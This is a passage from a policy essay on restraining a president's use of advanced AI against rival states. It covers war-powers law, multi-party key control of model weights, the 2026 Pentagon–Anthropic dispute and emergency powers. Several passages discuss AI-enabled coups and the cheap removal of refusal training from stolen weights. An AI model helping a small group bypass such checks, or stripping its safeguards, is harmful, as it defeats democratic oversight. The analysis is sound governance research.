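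A definition based on an attack's effect, such as disabling another state's nuclear forces, would avoid this, because it would apply however short the attack was and even if no soldiers took part. At the Brookings meeting, Bridgeman suggested defining "hostilities", greatly shortening the 60-day clock and giving someone the right to sue. She also thought delayed effective dates might attract support from both parties. Such a delay could suit a law on AI particularly well, because legislators would vote without knowing which party's president it would bind.

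A president might also order the attack as a *covert action*, an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3093, requires the president to approve each covert action in a written finding. The president normally also has to notify the intelligence committees of Congress within 48 hours of approving it and before the operation begins, but the committees have no power to block the operation.

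The requirement to notify them has three exceptions, which Patell and Guest describe:

- In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may tell only eight people, who are the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.
- The president may give no advance notice at all, as long as the committees learn of the operation "in a timely fashion" and get an explanation. The White House and Congress have long disagreed about what "timely" means.
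- After 180 days, the president can keep the full committees uninformed by telling the same eight people that the extraordinary circumstances continue.

Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest replacing "timely" with a fixed deadline, abolishing the 180-day exception, and notifying the armed services and foreign affairs committees about operations that might amount to a use of force.

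The covert-action statute also exempts "traditional military activities", and in 2018 Congress placed clandestine military operations in cyberspace in that category. The Pentagon must report sensitive cyber operations to the armed services committees, but generally has until 48 hours afterward to do so. The military could therefore begin an attack on a rival's nuclear command network without a covert-action finding or prior notice to anyone in Congress.

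Better notice would help a rival only indirectly. Members who learned of a plan could object in private, threaten the agency's budget or, in an extreme case, reveal it in a speech that the Constitution protects from prosecution. But they could not vote to stop the plan, and the rival would not know they had been told.

### The first-use bill as a model

The closest American model for prior consent is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act. Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey first introduced it in 2016 and have reintroduced it several times, but Congress has never passed it. The bill would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had both declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The president could still retaliate without a vote after determining that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally.

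The separate No First Use Act would declare that the United States will never use nuclear weapons first. That is simpler, but Congress could make an exception only by repealing the law.

| Arrangement | When the legislature votes | What happens if it does nothing | Who decides that there is an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | Usually after fighting starts | The operation should end after 60 days, but presidents have continued | The president |
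| German law | Before deployment | Troops stay at home | The government, subject to review by the Constitutional Court |
| British custom | Before, if the government asks | The government may act | The government |
| Restricting First Use bill | Before a first nuclear strike | No first strike | The president, who must find that an enemy has launched one |

The Lieu-Markey bill has two features worth copying in a law on AI. It applies to a single, extreme act, so Congress would not have to approve every raid or rescue. Its prohibition also stays in force without further votes, so a president cannot escape it by waiting or by vetoing a resolution. But the bill covers only nuclear weapons. An AI version would also have to cover conventional missiles, drones and cyberattacks used to disarm another state, and it would need a stricter definition of an emergency.

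A nuclear explosion leaves little doubt that someone has attacked, though the president might still mistake the attacker, or might act on a false warning of launch before any explosion. Identifying the source of a cyberattack can take weeks. If the law let the president strike first after "determining" that a rival had begun an AI-enabled attack, a dishonest president could falsely claim to have done so. The law could require stronger evidence, such as serious physical damage already caused by the attack, and make officials record that evidence for later review. The review would not restore a destroyed arsenal, but officials who expected it might be less willing to go along with an invented emergency.

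### Delay and self-defence

Opponents of prior consent argue that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack. This is a good reason to exempt self-defence, as every serious proposal does, but a weak one to exempt a planned first strike, since a government that has spent months preparing a strike can usually wait a few days for a vote.

But the exemption can easily grow. The Trump administration justified the 2026 attack on Iran as protecting American forces, the American homeland and allies including Israel. Patell and Guest warn that a government could defend using AI against a rival in the same way. The House resolution of June 2026 would have let American forces defend the country, its allies and its partners from "imminent attack", a phrase that presidents have stretched before.

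The Senate's version is a better model because it listed what the government could still do. American forces could defend themselves and the country, share intelligence, and help partners intercept Iranian retaliation. An AI law could allow the government to shoot down incoming missiles, cut an attacker off from its networks, and strike launchers that were firing, while requiring Congress's consent for an attack on a rival's whole nuclear force.

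If the United States had strong evidence that a rival was about to launch its whole arsenal, waiting for a vote might still lead to millions of deaths. An exception for this case would be open to abuse, but without one the law might be broken in the emergency, with most people's approval. Narrow wording can reduce the problem but probably cannot remove it.

### Leaks and deterrence

A vote would also deprive the attacker of surprise. That would hamper a raid to rescue hostages, and it is why May did not consult the Commons in 2018. When a strike is meant to disarm a nuclear rival, the loss of surprise is much of why a required vote reassures that rival, because its submarines could go to sea and its launchers could disperse while Congress debated. But the rival might fire instead of dispersing. Congress could reduce that danger by meeting in secret, but then the rival would get no warning,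 and more than 500 legislators might not keep the secret anyway.

The effect on deterrence depends on what the leading state wants to deter. In June 2026, Republicans warned that Iran would take the resolution against the war as a sign that it had no need to compromise, according to Jewish Insider. They may have been right, since a president who needs a vote to attack has less to threaten with. But a restraint law is supposed to weaken the threat to attack a state that has not attacked. It would leave in place the threat to retaliate, which is what deters an attack on the United States.

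Allies complicate this reply. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first to defend them, and some allies might worry that Congress would hesitate while a stronger neighbour's army overran them. A law limited to disarming strikes would still let the president send conventional forces to their aid, but it would remove one option that allied governments value, and some of them might respond by seeking their own nuclear weapons.

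### A legislature that favours the attack

Congress might also consent to the use of force. In 1964 it authorised force in Southeast Asia by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. Lyndon Johnson's administration had reported two attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the second of which almost certainly never happened. In 2002 Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq by large majorities, relying on intelligence about weapons that Iraq did not have. In both cases the executive controlled most of the information. After the raid on Venezuela, the House Republican Policy Committee circulated a memo that repeated the administration's legal case.

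Supporters of a required vote can reply that the president has to make that case in public, where opponents can answer it. Requiring Congress to name the target and the operation, as the Lieu-Markey bill would for a nuclear strike, would also stop a president from relying on an old, loosely worded authorisation. Neither reply is much comfort to a rival that both American parties regard as the main threat.

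Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on Congress's willingness to refuse. In the earlier example of layered limits, the rival held off only if the limits failed against a determined government no more than 25% of the time. Suppose a determined president would find a way to act without a vote half the time, and Congress, when asked, would approve the attack 60% of the time. The requirement would then fail 80% of the time. Closing every way around the vote would lower this to 60%. If those ways stayed open but Congress approved only 25% of the time, the requirement would fail 62.5% of the time. Only both changes together would lower the failure rate to the rival's 25% threshold.

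A rival would also have to reassess how much the requirement restrains the president after every American election. If Howell and Pevehouse's pattern holds, it would restrain a president most when the opposition controlled Congress, as it will from January 2027. But a president who expected an AI advantage to last could wait for a friendlier Congress, which might take office within two years.

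## Dividing control of AI systems among several parties

A president can go to war without asking Congress because the armed forces will carry out the order anyway. Multi-party control is meant to keep a president from using AI in the same way.

Large attacks now depend on the cooperation of planners, engineers, officers and lawyers, some of whom may refuse. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because a few people in control of capable systems would need far fewer helpers. Their report is about seizures of power at home, but the same check would also be lost for attacks on a rival state. Dividing control of the AI systems among several parties would restore some of it, since an attack would again need the cooperation of people who might refuse.

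### What each party could hold

An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and, as Patell and Guest note, cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The weights are therefore the most obvious thing to lock up, but several parties could also share control of other things.

| Asset | What a holder could do | Main weakness |
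|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Refuse to decrypt them | One stray copy defeats the arrangement |
| Computing power | Refuse to run the model, or shut it down | The government may have other data centres |
| The right to approve a use | Withhold consent for a particular operation | Something else has to enforce the refusal |
| Logs of what users asked and what the model did | Notice a forbidden use and report it | The holder finds out afterwards |

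Government departments have the expertise to judge a request, but their heads answer to the president. A congressional committee would be more independent, but it would need to know enough to decide. At present the Pentagon can "waive" normal reporting for its most secret programmes and brief only the leaders and a few staff of the relevant committees. Patell and Guest suggest ruling this out for weapons derived from AI.

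Judges have long experience of reviewing secret requests. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States, rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That rejection rate may understate the court's scrutiny, because its presiding judge reported that about a quarter of applications in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially after the court questioned them.

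Companies differ from the other candidates because they already hold something the government needs. They train the strongest models and run most of the data centres.

### What nuclear keys restrain

The American *two-person rule* requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, so that each can stop the other from misusing it. The two officers in a missile control centre must turn their keys together. Each squadron of Minuteman missiles has five control centres, and normally two of them must send the launch command.

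This quorum guards against a rogue crew, but it also makes a president's order harder to stop. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, pointed out that three of the five crews could refuse and the missiles would still launch. Advisers may object, and a general might refuse a plainly illegal order, but no law gives anyone a veto. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

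*Permissive action links* are coded locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. They stop a thief, a rogue officer or an allied government without the code, but not the government that issues the codes. Patell and Guest make the same point, although they also take the locks as evidence that a state can credibly lock a weapon.

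The Thor missiles in Britain came closer to restraining governments. Under a 1958 agreement, Britain deployed sixty of these American-built missiles between 1959 and 1963. Royal Air Force crews operated them and held the key that started a launch, while an American officer at each site held the key that armed the warhead. The procedure for launching an armed Thor therefore required both governments. But the United States had many other missiles and bombers, and Britain had its own nuclear bombers, so either could still have attacked the Soviet Union alone. Moscow also had little reason to feel reassured, since both keyholders were its adversaries.

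Thor is still the best of the three models for AI, because the two keys belonged to parties that could not command each other. Patell and Guest's idea of keeping American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction would apply the same principle to computing power. The United States could still use the chips remotely, but to attack a rival without losing them, it would have to seize them at the same time. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

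### How many keys

Suppose five key-holders decide independently whether to release an AI system for a particular operation, and each would approve an abusive order 30% of the time and a proper one 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). If any three can release the system, the chance that an abusive order is approved is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or about 16%. (There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, and five ways to choose four.) If all five must agree, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

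Unanimity looks much safer, but it would block many orders that a government should be able to give. A proper order passes 99% of the time under the three-of-five rule but only 59% under unanimity. Requiring four of the five would be a reasonable compromise, since 92% of proper orders and 3% of abusive ones would pass.

The results are much worse if one person chooses the key-holders. The table shows two such cases. In one, the president has appointed three loyalists who would approve anything, and the other two holders are independent. In the other, the president appoints all five, and there is a 20% chance that all are loyalists. Otherwise, each approves an abusive order 12.5% of the time.

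| Rule | Proper order passes | Abusive order passes: independent holders | Abusive order passes: three loyalists | Abusive order passes: 20% chance that all are loyalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99% | 16% | 100% | 21% |
| Four of five | 92% | 3% | 51% | 20% |
| All five | 59% | 0.2% | 9% | 20% |

In the last column, each holder considered alone approves an abusive order 30% of the time, the same rate as the independent holders, but requiring unanimity fails to stop such an order about eighty times as often. A stricter rule hardly helps, because it makes no difference when all five holders are loyal to the same person.

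A president who can dismiss key-holders can replace any who refuse, and so does not need to pick compliant ones at the start. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead, but the third official in line carried out the order. The public outcry that followed forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. If each replacement key-holder would approve with probability 0.3, a president has a 66% chance of finding a willing one within three tries. Fixed terms, different appointing bodies and protection from dismissal would therefore matter more than a sixth or seventh key.

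Whether the holders would refuse an order also depends on its target. Legislators, judges and companies would all lose power in a coup, so they have a selfish reason to refuse to help with one, but they have no such reason to protect a foreign rival. If each holder would approve an attack on a feared adversary 60% of the time, the three-of-five rule would allow it 68% of the time, more often than a single holder would.

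These calculations leave out ways to bypass the key-holders. A three-of-five scheme with independent holders would fail 16% of the time, within the 25% the rival tolerated in the earlier example of layered limits. But if there were also a 20% chance that the government had a second copy of the model, the failure rate would rise to 33%, and the rival would attack.

### One national project or several

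Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to prevent any small group from having exclusive use of the strongest AI. They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, audit them for secret loyalties, share information about the models' capabilities, and give several independent parties access to them. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directs enough of it to seize power.

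They also advise against merging frontier AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could end the race among American companies, which might leave more time for safety work, and it would have fewer sites to guard against thieves. In a 2024 paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson doubted both benefits because a central project might intensify the race with China and would be a bigger target for spies. They considered the concentration of power the strongest reason to oppose it.

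For a rival, the choice between one project and several is less clear. With a single project, the government has only one set of weights to secure, and outsiders have fewer sites to monitor. But whoever captured that project would control everything, and Beijing would probably see the project's creation as a bid for dominance.

Competition among several companies makes it harder for anyone to monopolise AI, but it does not give each company a veto over how the government uses AI, because the government needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could each do the job and each would independently accept an abusive use with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one accepts is 83%. Competition would restrain the government only if the law required more than one party to agree, for example by having one company hold the weights, another run the computers, and a court approve each sensitive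 use.

### Locks built into the system

Cryptographers already know how to divide a key. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a method called *secret sharing*, which uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose that the key is the number 7. The person dividing it picks a parabola that starts at 7, such as 7 + 2x + x², and gives five holders its heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three holders can reconstruct the curve and trace it back to 7. Two cannot, because many parabolas pass through two points. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps two holders from learning anything at all.)

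Dividing control of a cryptographic key among several people is a mature technique. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, requires at least three of seven trusted officers to attend when it uses the system's most important signing key. A government could use existing equipment to encrypt a model's weights and divide control of the key in the same way.

A divided key protects the weights only until its holders unlock them. Once a computer has decrypted the model, whoever controls that computer may be able to copy the model and can use it for a purpose the holders never approved. Cryptography can, in principle, let several parties run a model jointly without any of them ever having all of it, but this is still far too slow for the largest models.

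The holders would therefore need hardware they could trust. Some AI chips already sold for data centres can keep a model encrypted outside the processor and issue a signed report of what software they are running, but these protections work best against remote attackers. In 2025 academic researchers defeated similar protections on server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, which a government would have in its own data centres.

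A more ambitious proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, a secure device attached to AI chips that would let them run only workloads that meet agreed rules. Several parties might have to sign any change to the rules. Patell and Guest cite its designers' estimate that it could still take "several years" to develop. Even then, it would not control older chips or a secret data centre. Patell and Guest add that a model barred from designing weapons might still do research that someone else could turn into a weapon.

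Procedures can help in the meantime. Patell and Guest suggest that the government write down how it may use AI internally, keep models without safeguards away from most staff, audit any removal of safeguards, and use a public process to change a model's rules. Officials could break these procedures more easily than a lock, but more people would know if they did.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, an American company, tried to forbid certain government uses of its AI model, Claude, which US intelligence and defence agencies had used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous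 warfare. The Pentagon did not object to these terms at first. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of 9 January 2026 then extended the demand to all the department's AI contracts.

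Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

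Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help during that period. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. He never carried out the threat to compel supply, but in early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Liang calls the Pentagon's measures unprecedented.

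The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It also cited questions an executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links these questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

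Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own appeal route. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Lin noted that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. A senior Pentagon official wrote "I think we are very close here" to Amodei about a contract on 4 March, after the formal designation.

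The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the other law. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. This law, unlike the one in the San Francisco case, did not require a hostile motive, and the majority wrote that the question depended on Anthropic's actions rather than its reasons for them.

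On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

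### Whether a company should hold a veto

Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon than a veto would have given it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery. It also could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, so it would probably never have known if officials had secretly used Claude for a forbidden purpose. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had once proposed that the department call it for permission whenever it needed an exception. That would have been closer to sharing control, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage terms.

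The company did have some influence over future models. The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". In a fast-moving field, a supplier that withholds its next model can leave the government with an obsolete one. But withholding a model works only if no competitor offers one as good, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

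The government has a serious case against a private veto. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and soldiers' lives may depend on software working as they expect. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that people accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority called the chance of an overly constrained model failing during an operation "deeply sobering". Amodei himself had acknowledged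 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

These arguments justify choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but they are a weaker justification for punishing the supplier that refuses. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between giving in and being designated a security threat. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should not ask for restrictions.

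The democratic objection is also much weaker if Congress creates the veto. Elected legislators would then have decided which uses need a second key and who holds it, and they could later repeal the veto. Congress would probably have to legislate anyway before a company could safely build a lock into its models. The appeals court read the law to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, so a lock designed to deny the government certain uses might make its maker a supply chain risk. A statute could explicitly authorise the lock and protect the key-holder from retaliation.

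The restrictions that Anthropic defended would have reassured a Chinese official no more than the similar clauses in the Senate bills would, and the company's terms expressly permitted offensive cyber operations. The dispute did show that an American company could publicly refuse the Pentagon and win at least one case in court. It also showed that the government would try very hard to avoid limits on its use of AI.

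If China were the leader, its companies would be even weaker veto holders. Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company could hardly expect a Chinese court to protect it from the Communist Party.

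## How emergency powers and secret legal opinions override limits

A legal limit restrains a president only as long as the president's own lawyers agree that it applies. They may advise that an emergency gives the president another power, or that the Constitution lets the president ignore the limit. They may also decide in secret that the limit does not mean what Congress thought it meant. Administrations have done all three since 1950. Courts and officials have stopped some of these actions, but usually only after months or years.

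### Emergencies declared under statute

The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. *Good Governance Paper No. 18* (Just Security, 2020) recounts that Justice Robert Jackson thought the framers had left them out on purpose and suspected that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Nearly all the emergency powers presidents use today therefore come from Congress.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency, names the statutes to be used, publishes the declaration and sends it to Congress. The act does not define an emergency. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) counts 137 provisions that a declaration can unlock, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. Nearly 100 of them require only the declaration, according to *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026).

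An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a short notice. Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reproduces the 2024 notice for the emergency that followed the September 11 attacks. The justification for a twenty-fourth year was that "the terrorist threat continues". The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that a 1979 emergency over Iran is still in force. It also lists two others, from 1980 and 2020, that presidents appear never to have renewed or ended.

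Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto, but it lost that power in the *Chadha* ruling. If the president vetoes the measure, Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published in Notice & Comment, Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko counts 54 emergencies in force, up from 30 in 2013. President Trump declared another in August 2026, over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

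A president can use an emergency declaration to get money that Congress has refused. In February 2019 Congress gave Trump much less than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency there, remarking "I didn't need to do this." The declaration allowed the administration to redirect $3.6 billion under a military construction law. Both chambers voted twice that year to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Appeals judges ruled that the administration had overstepped its powers, but building continued during the lawsuits. President Biden stopped the work in January 2021, before the Supreme Court had decided whether it was legal.

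A future president could try the same thing if Congress refused to pay for a special military data centre. An explicit ban on building one might not stop the president either, because the construction law lets the Pentagon act "without regard to any other provision of law" when an emergency requires the use of the armed forces.

### What emergency laws allow over AI companies

No emergency statute clearly suspends a ban on using AI for a specific purpose, so declaring an emergency would not by itself make a forbidden first strike lawful. Multi-party control is more vulnerable to emergency powers, because several of these statutes apply to the companies and machines it depends on.

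The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the emergency law that presidents use most. To use it, a president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president may then regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that this power could let the government control foreigners' access to American computing power.

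IEEPA gives the president less power over a purely American company. Goitein explains that it lets the president seize property outright only when the United States is fighting or has been attacked, and only if the property belongs to a foreign enemy, so a president could not easily use it to take an American laboratory's model weights. But it might let the president forbid the laboratory from dealing with a foreign key-holder, or from keeping chips in another country as a guarantee of good behaviour, as Patell and Guest have suggested.

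The main power in the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of an American company's other customers, and it requires no declared emergency. It is unclear whether the act can also force a company to drop its conditions. Hegseth's threat to use it against Anthropic never reached a court. The act's regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and an AI company could argue that its usage restrictions are such terms. The government would reply that the rule covers ordinary commercial terms such as payment, and that a supplier cannot use it to control how the armed forces fight.

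The act's other powers are also disputed. President Biden used it in 2023 to demand information about the most powerful AI models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reports that critics objected because Congress had designed the act to secure supplies for defence. In an emergency, some of the act's limits no longer apply. Diamond writes that Trump used a declared energy emergency to waive restrictions on directing investment in domestic industry. The only legal condition for the waiver was that an emergency existed, so a court had almost nothing to check. The Brennan Center lists five decisions under that part of the act on a single day in April 2026. A president could perhaps use the same waiver to pay for computing capacity that no outside key-holder controlled.

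Another emergency power lets the president take over or shut down communications facilities. No court has decided whether a data centre counts as one. Even if it doesn't, a president might use the power to cut off a key-holder who had to approve operations over a network.

### Open defiance and the steel mills

A president can also claim that the Constitution permits what a statute forbids. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had considered giving presidents this power five years earlier and decided against it. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman, and he returned the mills the same day.

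Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than the Court's main one. It sorts presidential actions into three categories:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate.
- **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
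- **Congress has forbidden it, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the action is lawful only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot limit.

If Congress banned AI-enabled strikes meant to disarm another state and a president ordered one anyway, the president's power would be at its weakest. The president's lawyers would have to argue that the ban is unconstitutional because the commander in chief alone decides how to fight. Lawyers defending the ban would reply that the Constitution lets Congress declare war and make rules for the armed forces. As Goitein reads *Youngstown*, a president may disregard a statute only if Congress exceeded its authority in passing it.

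The president's argument would be weak if the strike were unprovoked, because the power to start a war belongs to Congress. It would be strong if enemy missiles were already in the air, because the Supreme Court held in 1863 that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress. A law that prevented this would probably be unconstitutional. The hardest case is one in which the president believes that a rival is about to attack and that the forbidden method offers the best chance of stopping it. Congress would have a stronger argument if the ban expressly allowed narrow defensive measures, because the president could not then claim that the ban left the country helpless.

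The Supreme Court has very rarely let a president openly defy Congress. In 2015 it allowed presidents to ignore a statute on how passports describe a birth in Jerusalem, ruling that only the president can recognise foreign governments. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, saying that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of Congress in foreign affairs.

A careful lawyer would therefore try to avoid the lowest ebb. If some earlier statute could be read as permitting the strike, the president could claim to be acting with the approval of Congress. The steel companies could challenge Truman in court because they had lost their mills, but if the president acted on a secret legal opinion, people outside the government might not know there was anything to challenge.

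### Wiretaps outside the law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 set very explicit limits. Congress passed it after investigations revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for decades. The act declared that it and the criminal wiretap laws were the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance, and it made violations a crime. It also covered wartime, allowing wiretaps without court orders for 15 days after Congress declared war.

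On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to work outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The agency began intercepting some international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants, and collecting records of many more communications in bulk. John Yoo wrote the main legal opinion the following month. He worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of Justice Department lawyers whose advice the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly restricted the president's power to conduct searches for national security, so lawyers should read FISA as leaving that power intact.

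In a 2009 report on the programme, the inspectors general of five agencies found that Yoo's opinion did not discuss *Youngstown* or the 15-day rule for wartime. The White House had told no other lawyer in the office about the programme, so no colleague could point out what was missing.

Yoo left in 2003, and the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith took over the office that autumn. Goldsmith concluded that parts of the programme had no sound legal basis. In March 2004 James Comey, standing in for a seriously ill attorney general, refused to approve its renewal. Bush renewed it anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of Comey's. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and other senior officials then prepared to resign, and within days Bush agreed to suspend the part they objected to most, the bulk collection of internet records.

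The wiretaps continued, but the Justice Department now argued that Congress had implicitly authorised them when it authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. In Jackson's scheme, this argument moved the programme from the category where presidential power is weakest to the one where it is strongest, although Congress had passed no new law.

The New York Times had learned of the programme by late 2004 but held the story for about a year at the administration's request, before publishing it in December 2005. The administration placed the wiretaps under the FISA court in January 2007, more than five years after they began.

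Those responsible for the programme faced few consequences, and nobody was charged for running it. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that it was illegal, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the journalists, scholars and lawyers who had sued could not prove they had been monitored. In 2008 Congress made much of the surveillance legal, with some supervision by the FISA court, and gave the telephone companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits.

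This is a worse precedent for an AI law than the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials mostly evaded a loosely worded ban. FISA was clear and carried criminal penalties, but the government stopped following it within a month of a national emergency. Officials who might have refused to break the law had a legal opinion that they were not breaking it, which would also have made them very hard to prosecute.

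The government also drafts orders in advance for various worst-case scenarios. The Fulcrum describes these drafts, called presidential emergency action documents, as needing only a president's signature. They are secret, so a rival could not know whether any of them claimed a power to override limits on AI.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

Statutes sometimes restrain a president who claims emergency powers, and the best recent evidence comes from tariffs. In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to tax imports from nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The act lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority did not think this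 included the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

Three of the six also applied a rule that the president must show clear approval from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and they saw no exception to it for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to settle the case.

Trump ordered an end to the IEEPA tariffs the same day. But Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that he imposed replacements within hours under Section 122 of a 1974 trade law. That law limits such tariffs to 15% and to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The new 10% tariffs ended in July, and importers are now suing over those too, according to Bramwell (2026), *Trump's Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds*.

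By August the government had refunded more than $100 billion of an estimated $166 billion in tariffs, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs*. The administration has tried to limit the remaining refunds (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*). Trump also renewed the emergency in March.

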